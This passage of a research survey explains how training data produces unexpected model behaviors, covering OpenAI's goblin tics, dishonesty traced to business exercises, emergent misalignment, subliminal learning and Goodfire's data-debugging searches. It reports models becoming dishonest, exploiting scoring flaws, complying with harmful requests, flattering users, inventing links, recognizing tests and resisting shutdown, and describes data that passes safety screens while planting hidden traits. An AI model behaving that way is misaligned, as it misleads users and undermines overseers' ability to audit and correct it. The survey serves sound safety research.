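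The failure came from the combination of that last stage with the earlier fine-tuning. The rewards and questions in the last stage were sound, so an auditor who searched only its data would have found no fault. Because Barzdukas and colleagues built the model to fail in this way, it shows only that the effect is possible, and they say that it may not resemble natural failures.

SURF and TURF also handle only one prompt and one answer at a time, so they don't cover longer conversations. In a separate test, Murray and colleagues put earlier exchanges before the questions about true inventions. Tülu 3 then denied fewer of the inventions, even when the earlier exchanges showed the model correcting someone. Cues found with single questions may therefore have less effect in the middle of a conversation, but other cues could appear only there.

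Both tools also depend on a language model to describe the relevant feature in words. Describing prompts this way worked better than embedding them whole, which mixed wording with subject matter, but some cues may have no natural description. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5 whether 2+5=7 in about 60 different wordings, 20 times each. The model wrongly answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They saw no clear pattern in the wordings that triggered the error. A language model would probably give those two questions the same ten attributes. If so, TURF couldn't tell them apart even if Anthropic released the training data.

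## Training data whose effects appear outside its own subject

TURF looks for training answers that resemble a faulty answer, so it doesn't work when nothing in the responsible data resembles the behavior. This can happen with side effects, which are changes in behavior outside the subject of the data that caused them. For example, training on computer code can change a model's answers to questions about everyday life. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) studies side effects that are also unwanted and unexpected. It lists earlier work containing 90 datasets that cause such effects and adds 6,575 automatically generated ones.

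Side effects differ in how easily someone reading the data could notice the cause:

| Training data | What a reader would see | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a playful style | Many goblins, once someone counts them | Goblins in other styles |
| Business exercises | Ordinary commercial skills | Dishonesty |
| Code with security flaws | Bad code | Harmful answers on other subjects |
| Outdated bird names | Birds | A nineteenth-century persona |
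| Lists of numbers from a model told to love owls | Numbers | A preference for owls |

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model, was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

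Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of these, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its answers as in the rest.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Investigators used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher.

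This still didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins in other styles, so OpenAI tracked how often it used the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the instructions were present.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse models' answers as training examples. OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

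OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed the goblin mentions as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress them.

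OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, which would be the most direct test of its explanation. The comparison of answers to the same task is still good evidence that the reward favored goblins. A simple word search was enough to find the affected data, but only after someone thought to search for goblins.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests one reason a habit might spread between styles. Researchers trained a model to respond to web text under a persona's instructions as it would by default, then trained it to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored, again under that persona. For a persona called Playful Mentor, the first step reduced a measure of how narrowly this exploitation stayed within the persona from 18.5 points to −0.1. A habit learned in a style close to the model's default may therefore spread more easily, though OpenAI doesn't report how close the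 Nerdy style was.

### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7's training included exercises in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, such as scammers. In its May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic states that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". The company left these exercises out of Opus 4.8's training.

The statement appears in a passage about Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated retail business. Andon Labs ran the test and found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behavior it had seen in other recent models. Opus 4.8 also made less money than Opus 4.7 because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

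Anthropic says there that it monitors how different training environments affect alignment, but it doesn't describe how it traced the dishonesty to these exercises. It gives no date for the discovery, no rates of dishonesty with and without the exercises, and no examples from them. Ye and colleagues write that the discovery came after deployment, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this in the system card. Training that rewards good deals could also reward bluffing, but in the passage Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

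The new model was more honest in other tests. According to Anthropic's announcement, Opus 4.8 was about a quarter as likely as Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Other parts of the training may have changed between the two versions, so this doesn't show that removing the exercises caused the improvement.

Removing the business exercises may also have made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suspects this in *Claude Opus 4.8*, citing attack success rates of 0.26% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Opus 4.7. His explanation is plausible, since the exercises had taught the model to deal with adversaries, but it is only an inference from the system card. If he is right, the exercises taught a useful defense as well as an unwanted behavior, and the model lost both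 when they were removed.

### Insecure code and old bird names

Sometimes the data does contain something odd, but a reader would expect it to have a different effect. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe the best-known example of emergent misalignment, from an experiment by Betley and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned a chatbot on requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. After this training, the chatbot was more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A programmer who read the data would expect the model to write insecure code, but probably not to give malicious advice about everyday life.

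In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They gave 2,000 prompts from real users to four models trained on insecure code. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil), and the average was 27.7. Harmless data can have similar effects. One of their datasets consists of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

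Betley and colleagues also found an effect that has little to do with harm, which they call weird generalization. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each training example pairs a request for a kind of bird with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). After fine-tuning on these names, GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in models with downloadable weights.

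Clarke and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the rest of the training data. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on 600 examples with old bird names, and at most 10% of the answers to general questions showed the persona. When the training data also included 20,000 examples with modern bird names, the figures rose to 71.9% and 77.3%, though only for prompts that shared a certain feature with the old-name examples. An auditor who trained a model on the old-name examples alone would have wrongly concluded that they were nearly harmless.

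### Explanations of emergent misalignment

One explanation is that the model adopts a persona. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers, and fine-tuning may make it act more like the kind who would have written the new data. Someone who knowingly supplies insecure code may be malicious in general, and someone who uses Audubon's bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Earlier studies found features in models' activations that seemed to correspond to such personas, and adjusting these features could strengthen or weaken the behavior.

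A related explanation is that different harmful datasets push a model's activations in one common direction, which represents misalignment in general. Li and colleagues argue instead that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, in which training affects prompts more strongly the closer they are to the training data. They tested this on 12 combinations of model and dataset, using insecure code and bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports:

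1. Before fine-tuning, record the model's activations for every training prompt and average them to find the center of the training data.
2. Measure how far each of 822 test prompts is from that center. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.
3. Fine-tune the model, collect its answers to the test prompts and score how evil they are.
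4. Sort the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and compare each group's distance with its average score.

Prompts closer to the training data received more evil answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean the score fell with every increase in distance. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. These figures overstate how predictable individual answers are, because averaging 20 prompts removes much of the noise and the figures come from the best-performing layer of each model. But the pattern appeared across many layers.

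The format of the data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a wrong answer about who can donate blood became a program with the same mistake. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code format, even though the content was the same.

The common direction didn't extend across formats. In Olmo 3.1, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the medical direction from its activations lowered this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

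The evidence against personas is weaker. Li and colleagues instructed four models to be evil without fine-tuning them and found that, on average, distance hardly affected how evil their answers were. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on a general evil persona. However, the correlation for Olmo 3.1 was nearly the same with the evil instructions (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). Fine-tuning could also produce the distance pattern by making a persona more likely in some contexts than in others.

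A question's distance from the center of the training data helps predict where misalignment will appear, but it can't show that a dataset is harmful, because harmless data also has a center. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could produce evil scores with spreads of 52 to 74 points, and distance didn't reliably explain which additions made the answers worse.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also supports the view that the spread follows regular patterns. It compared how often models showed a trained persona inside and outside the subject of the training data. The rate inside predicted the rate outside, even for models left out of the original calculation. The inside rate typically explained 67% of the variation in the outside rate for an unsafe persona and 94% for a sycophantic one. Developers could use the inside rate to estimate how far a behavior has spread,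 but only after fine-tuning a model and noticing the behavior inside the training subject.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the lengths of the training responses largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviors separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. A low overall rate could also hide a large change in one behavior.

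### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Syla and Li describe the standard experiment, by Cloud and colleagues. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune another model, the student, on these lists, which contain only numbers. The student becomes much more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal.

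Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' shared starting point. If teacher and student begin with the same parameters, then under certain conditions, training the student on anything the teacher generates moves it toward the teacher. The lists did not have this effect when the two models had different starting points, which suggested that a shared base model was necessary.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small Pythia and OLMo models. They measured each student's probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal and compared it with that of control students trained on lists from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students had a higher probability than every control, and how much higher their probability typically was than a matched control's.

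| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial parameters but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different initial parameters and pre-training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
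| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students also became worse at predicting ordinary text, so these figures may not apply to normal development.

Researchers disagree about which features of the number lists carry the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones, keeping only the frequencies with which the biased teacher chose its first numbers. These random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So for some models, much of the signal is that certain numbers are slightly too common. Earlier studies of larger chatbots found that shuffling the numbers between lists removed most of the effect, so the order or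 context of the numbers seems to matter in those models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instructions work like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns to add the same vector. In its experiments, students always learned to do this, even when their answers didn't show the trait, so a test of behavior alone could miss a change inside the model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes another proposal, that the signal comes from the few points in a list of numbers where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers.

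Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Much less text can be enough when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In one such method, the student writes a text and learns to match the probability the teacher gives every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred texts, each used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A preference for bears also passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. An auditor who read the texts would have found nothing from the teacher, because the student had written them and the researchers had removed any that mentioned bears.

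### How tiny correlations add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general explanation, which Syla and Li set out in detail. It concerns the probability that a model gives a response *r* to a prompt *p* under a system prompt *s*, such as "You really love owls." The main hypothesis is that this probability depends on two lists of numbers, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and response together:

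log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Each list has roughly 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible prompts and responses. Measurements on several language models support the approximation.

Writing ∅ for an empty system prompt, the effect of *s* on a response's log probability is then:

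log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p, ∅) ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩, where v = φ(s) − φ(∅)

The list *v* is the direction of the behavior. A sentence praising owls has a large positive dot product with the owl direction. For most other responses, the dot product is small and may be positive or negative.

Fine-tuning without a system prompt raises the total log probability of the training answers. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that it mainly changes φ(∅), to φ′(∅), and leaves ψ nearly the same. The total is then:

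Σᵢ log P′(rᵢ | pᵢ) ≈ ⟨φ′(∅), Σᵢ ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ)⟩

Training therefore moves the model's default in the direction of the sum of the examples. If that sum has a positive dot product with *v*, the model will behave somewhat as if it had the system prompt.

Suppose every example has length 1 and a cosine similarity of just 0.01 with *v*, and otherwise points in a random direction. With 10,000 examples, the parts along *v* add up to 100. The random parts mostly cancel, and their combined length is only about √10,000, which is also 100. The sum then has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with *v*:

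| Examples | Cosine similarity of their sum with *v* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.995 |

Real examples often share other directions too, such as that of a helpful answer, and these don't cancel.

The owl teacher's lists have a positive correlation with *v* on average because it wrote them under the owl prompt. Suppose the prompt raises the chance of the number 747 from 1% to 1.5% and lowers the chances of all other numbers in proportion. The average gain in log probability for each number is:

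0.015 × ln(1.5) + 0.985 × ln(0.985 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0011

A list of ten numbers is then typically only about 1% more probable under the owl prompt than without it, so a single list is almost no evidence that the prompt was used. But if the numbers are independent, the gains in natural-log probability from 10,000 lists add up to about 110, which makes the dataset more than 10⁴⁷ times as probable under the owl prompt. An auditor can see this overwhelming evidence only by examining the lists together with the right prompt in mind.

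The same reasoning applies to ordinary preference data. For a pair with preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, Aden-Ali and colleagues calculate how much the system prompt strengthens the preference:

Δ = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

If the difference in log probability between the two answers is 2.0 with the owl prompt and 1.6 without it, Δ is 0.4. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026) describes a test of this idea. The team scored an existing preference dataset with an Olmo 2 model, kept the highest-scoring tenth, and removed anything directly related to the target behavior, such as every example that mentioned the animal when the target was a favorite animal. They then fine-tuned several models on the remaining examples without a system prompt. When asked about budgeting, one model warned about large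 bills, calling them "the elephant in the bushes".

The selected pairs are responsible for the behavior but don't form a coherent subgroup, because they share only a slight tendency to favor answers that the system prompt would also favor. A slice discovery method that looks for similar examples would be unlikely to group them.

The team's theorem shows that the fine-tuned model's preferences on the selected pairs will correlate with those that the system prompt produces, but it doesn't predict how often the behavior will appear in conversation. The theory also assumes that different models have roughly the same ψ, which would let an effect pass between them. That assumption fits the results with preference data better than those with number lists, where transfer between different models was usually weak.

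Checking examples one at a time can miss data that causes misalignment, as well as data that causes odd preferences. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

An auditor can instead look for a system prompt that would explain the whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method called SALVE to search for a prompt with which the model would already favor the preferred answers. The researchers tested SALVE on preference data selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to make models sycophantic or misaligned. It detected these traits in the selected data and almost always returned generic prompts for randomly chosen preference data.

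## Predicting behavior from a model's internal reading of the data

SALVE searches for one system prompt that would explain a whole dataset. Auditors can also run every example through a model before training and record its activations, some of which correspond to concepts such as flattery or refusal. If the preferred answers in a preference dataset activate "refusal" less than the rejected ones, training on that dataset will probably make the model refuse less often. A program can check thousands of concepts this way, including some that nobody would have thought to test, whereas most of the attribution methods described earlier start from a behavior that someone has already noticed.

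### Turning activations into concepts

A concept can correspond to a direction in a model's activations. Goodfire found one such direction by comparing harmful answers with refusals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this procedure to find directions for traits, called persona vectors. Their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

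A sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples, finds directions without a list of traits. It is a small network that turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

a = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Va + c

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, *a* is the longer list, whose entries are the features, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns the numbers in W, V, b and c, and f sets weak entries to zero. Training brings *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping most entries of *a* at zero.

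Limiting how many features can be active at once tends to make each feature more specific. Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers, one for legal language and one for French, and many of the texts are French contracts with activations (2, 2). An autoencoder with only the features "legal" and "French" must activate both to reconstruct one of these contracts. With a third feature that points halfway between them, it needs to activate only that one.

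A language model then names each feature by comparing texts that activate it with texts that don't. A short name rarely covers everything that activates a feature, so auditors still have to read examples.

### Screening for a trait chosen in advance

Developers can screen training data with Projection Difference, one of the fast attribution methods described earlier. They apply it to a persona vector and flag the examples with the highest scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this catches examples that content filters based on language models miss.

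The vectors can be very accurate on clear cases. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) built similar vectors for six traits, including formality and overconfidence. These vectors separated answers showing a trait from neutral ones with F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers to show or avoid the trait, so real training data would be harder to sort.

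Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict how a whole dataset will change one chosen behavior. Their method, MDF, averages the model's activations at the last token of every training example. It then adds a multiple of this average, *h*, to the activations while the untrained model answers test questions:

x′ = x + αh

The average keeps what the examples share, so MDF might detect slight tendencies like those behind subliminal learning. The researchers tested this on datasets built to give a model a preference. People and language models had first screened out anything that seemed related to that preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each preference when asked for its favorite animal, place or leader.

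| Preference | Before training | After training | MDF's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

MDF predicted the right direction in three of the four cases, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. A keyword search and GPT-4o detected nothing in any of them. However, the researchers tried values of α between 0 and 8 and used the best result as the prediction, and an auditor wouldn't know which value was best until after training.

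In a second test, on unsafe answers, MDF correctly predicted a rise for all four datasets. But it predicted larger rises for two sets of harmless instructions than for two sets of computer code, when the code actually caused the larger rises. MDF took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it may be useful as a quick warning, but these results don't support using it to choose between datasets.

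### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Persona vectors and MDF require someone to choose the behavior first. Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, designed a search that doesn't. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on example answers, then ran the resulting model on Dolci, a preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train the Olmo models. The search relies on an autoencoder with about 65,000 features, which captured 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci. The search can't detect anything that appears only in the other 17%.

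The main search starts from concepts in the answers:

1. Group features that tend to be active on the same texts. This produced 814 groups, each closer to a whole concept than a single feature is.
2. For each pair of answers, add up how often each group's features are active in either answer. Use these totals to sort the pairs into 512 clusters with similar content.
3. In each pair, give a feature +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over each group of features.
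4. For every combination of cluster and group, subtract the average score outside the cluster from the average inside it.
5. Keep the combinations for which this difference has the same sign in both halves of the data, and rank them by the smaller of the two differences.

Suppose the "refusal" group has ten features. In one pair, six of them are active only in the rejected answer and one only in the preferred answer, so the pair scores (1 − 6) / 10 = −0.5. If the average score is −0.3 among requests framed as fiction and −0.05 elsewhere, the difference is −0.25. Training would then probably weaken refusals of these requests in particular.

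Step 2 ignores which answer was preferred, because otherwise the clusters would already contain the pattern that step 4 tests for. Step 4 compares each cluster with the rest of the data because preferred answers may be longer on average, which would activate more features throughout the data.

The sign check in step 5 is weak by itself because the two halves agree in sign about half the time even when there is no real effect, and there are about 417,000 combinations of cluster and group. Ranking by the smaller difference does more to keep chance findings off the top of the list.

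A second search starts from the prompts. It groups features that are active on similar prompts, selects the preference pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a group, and tests how the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs differ. This can distinguish data that favors refusing dangerous requests from data that favors refusing harmless ones.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Goodfire states in *Predictive Data Debugging*, its announcement of the work, that it can predict which behaviors preference training will strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9. To get this figure, Bhalla and colleagues collected the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after training it on Dolci. They ran the autoencoder on both sets of answers and measured how much each group of features had changed. R² is the share of the variation in these changes that the predictions account for, with 1 being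 a perfect fit.

An R² of 0.9 therefore describes how well the search predicts changes across groups of features on prompts from the training data, not the share of behaviors it predicts. The same autoencoder measures both the prediction and the outcome, so a behavior it fails to represent can't lower the score. Preference training is also meant to make a model's answers more like the preferred ones, so one would expect a fair amount of agreement anyway.

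The figure applies only to the search that starts from answers. The search that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58 and found most of the strangest behaviors Goodfire reports. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this R² is lower because many of the search's clusters contain only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, its platform for model developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Outside researchers could attempt one, since Dolci and Llama-3.1-8B are available to download.

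### What the searches found

The search that starts from answers found many pairs in Dolci in which the preferred answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses. Many of these requests use a fictional setting as an excuse. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. Before training on Dolci, Llama-3.1-8B refused a request, supposedly for a thriller, about making a handgun fully automatic, but after training it complied.

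Two Olmo models trained on Dolci and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on Tülu 3's preference data also complied with more harmful requests after preference training. They refused fewer harmless requests too, so the training seems to have made them more compliant in general.

The other cases came from the search that starts from prompts:

- **Invented links.** When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more web links. The researchers checked them by hand and found that nearly all were made up.
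- **Flattery about physics.** The model praised users who sent it pseudo-profound or meaningless ideas about physics. Its scores on general tests of flattery barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.
- **Odd fan fiction.** In one cluster, users asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers described this in vivid detail and the rejected ones politely declined. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.
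- **Recognizing tests.** The model became better at naming the public test from which a question came, which makes its scores on those tests harder to trust.

Each of these behaviors became more common after training. These increases are better evidence than the overall R² that the search can reveal specific problems, though the researchers chose which clusters to report. A developer probably would not have written a test for the fan fiction.

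### Which repairs worked

Bhalla and colleagues tried several fixes. Filtering removes examples that express an unwanted concept, or just the tokens that express it. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, and inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior. Developers remove the steering or the instruction after training.

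Asking for an unwanted behavior can reduce it because the model then has less to learn from the example. For steering and inoculation prompting, the researchers write the loss on one pair as:

loss = −log σ(βΔ + λA)

A preference pair's push on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λA). Δ is how far training has already moved the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and A is how much the steering or the instruction favors the preferred answer. β and λ weight the two terms, and σ converts their sum into a number between 0 and 1. At the start of training, Δ is 0. If A is also 0, the expression equals 0.5. If λA is 2, it equals about 0.12, so the pair changes the model about a quarter as much.

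| Behavior | Result of the best repair |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Refusals recovered, with most of the gain in general performance kept |
| Invented links | A statistically significant fall, but not to the level before training |
| Flattery about physics | Lower on average, but not significantly |
| Odd fan fiction | Lower on average, but not significantly |
| Recognizing tests | Lower on average, but not significantly |

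Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can stop a model from learning a behavior, while a stronger reward correction can also push the model in the opposite direction. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve results here.

After the researchers removed the matching preference pairs, training still made the model somewhat more willing to write the fan fiction. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the example answers from an earlier stage of Olmo's training. The removed pairs were probably only part of the responsible subgroup, and other pairs that encouraged fan fiction may have strengthened what the model had already learned.

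The repairs also depend on developers being able to remove one concept without affecting others. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with five kinds of formatting, including bold text, emojis and tables, because a program can count them exactly. Repairs aimed at one kind usually reduced the others too. Repairs based on autoencoder features had fewer side effects but removed less of the formatting they targeted, perhaps because the autoencoder splits "bold" into several narrower features.

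*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured how much sparse autoencoder features interact. The study kept or removed different combinations of features and checked whether their separate effects predicted the combined effect. Allowing for interactions between pairs of features improved the predicted ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings. In one setting, the measure of ranking accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78. The effects of autoencoder features were still closer to additive than those of arbitrary directions in the same activations, so treating the features as independent is a reasonable start but loses information.

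### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues also planted behaviors in the data to test whether they could remove them. In one test, inspired by OpenAI's goblins, they rewrote about 5% of the example answers and 5% of the preference pairs so that the example answers and the preferred answer in each pair kept mentioning goblins. The model trained on this data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Reward shaping, steering, inoculation prompting and filtering individual tokens all greatly reduced this.

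Goodfire states that its search both identified and removed the goblins. The paper's experiment mainly tests removal, because the researchers built the goblin direction from separate examples commissioned for the purpose. Goblins are also easy to find. There were 13,680 altered preference pairs, about 50 times as many as in a typical cluster from the search that starts from prompts, and a simple word count would have found them. Filtering tokens was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness, which no single word identifies.

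### Reading the data with a different model

Goodfire argues that developers can measure what a model will learn by having that model read the data before training, but can only guess if they use an outside model. Two other groups used outside models and still found unwanted patterns.

The toolkit from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which linked mathematics prompts to "I hope it is correct" in Tülu 3's data, can process any text with Llama 3.3 70B. It records the highest activation of each sparse autoencoder feature in each document, then looks for features that often occur together but have dissimilar names. In one test, researchers hid ten texts with planted patterns, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder recovered the patterns, but a language model that read the texts directly found them only when the texts were in certain orders.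 The language model also missed the "hope" pattern in Tülu 3's data.

Features can identify what a text does as well as what it is about. When the researchers searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the autoencoder returned a text that kept repeating itself. But the search can use only features that the autoencoder has learned and someone has described. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no published description, possibly because Goodfire, which made the autoencoder, had removed many of the harmful features, which a safety auditor would especially want.

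In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven preference datasets. They embedded both answers in each pair, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a small autoencoder on the differences. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

| Work | Model that reads the data | Features | Check on a trained model |
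|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | Llama 3.3 70B | 65,536 | Tested the published Tülu 3 |
| Movva and colleagues | An OpenAI embedding model | 32 per dataset | Retrained a reward model with some labels swapped |
| Bhalla and colleagues | The model they go on to train | About 65,000, in 814 groups | Compared the model before and after training, with and without repairs |

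On average, the 32 features predicted which answer people preferred with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model (a model trained to predict preferences). Guessing gives 0.5, so a list short enough for a person to read achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The analysis excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings probably don't show whether an answer is right.

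In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability made an answer 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. The examples suggest that people disliked these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with their questions. A model trained on their choices could wrongly learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

On LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, refusing lowered the chance of winning by 31 points. Many of the refused requests were harmful, so voters were often choosing the unsafe answer, as in the pairs Goodfire found in Dolci. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Developers who mix the two datasets would therefore train on contradictory preferences.

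Movva and colleagues then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores did not change significantly. These pairs are therefore one subgroup responsible for the reward model's poor safety judgments, though the test doesn't measure how much safer a chatbot trained with the new reward model would be.

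## How well researchers and language models predict effects by reading the data

An auditor can also predict what a model will learn by reading the training examples, without examining the model's activations. The largest test of this kind uses the 6,575 datasets that Ye and colleagues released in November 2026. Each contains about 150 prompts with answers, and training on it makes Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, more likely to show one of eight behaviors. These include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, telling people they can drive after drinking, and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. An automated search found the datasets, so the share that auditors get wrong doesn't show how often they would be wrong about ordinary data.

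### What counts as a surprising side effect

Ye and colleagues set three criteria:

- The effect has to occur. The fine-tuned model answers 75 to 96 test prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behavior. The average has to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning, and at least three answers have to score above zero.
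- The data should look ordinary. A language model compares pairs of datasets and picks the one that looks more like real post-training data. Each dataset goes through 16 comparisons, which produce a rating similar to a chess player's.
- Readers should not expect the effect. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, each read the whole dataset and choose one of the eight behaviors. The more of them that choose wrongly, the more surprising the dataset.

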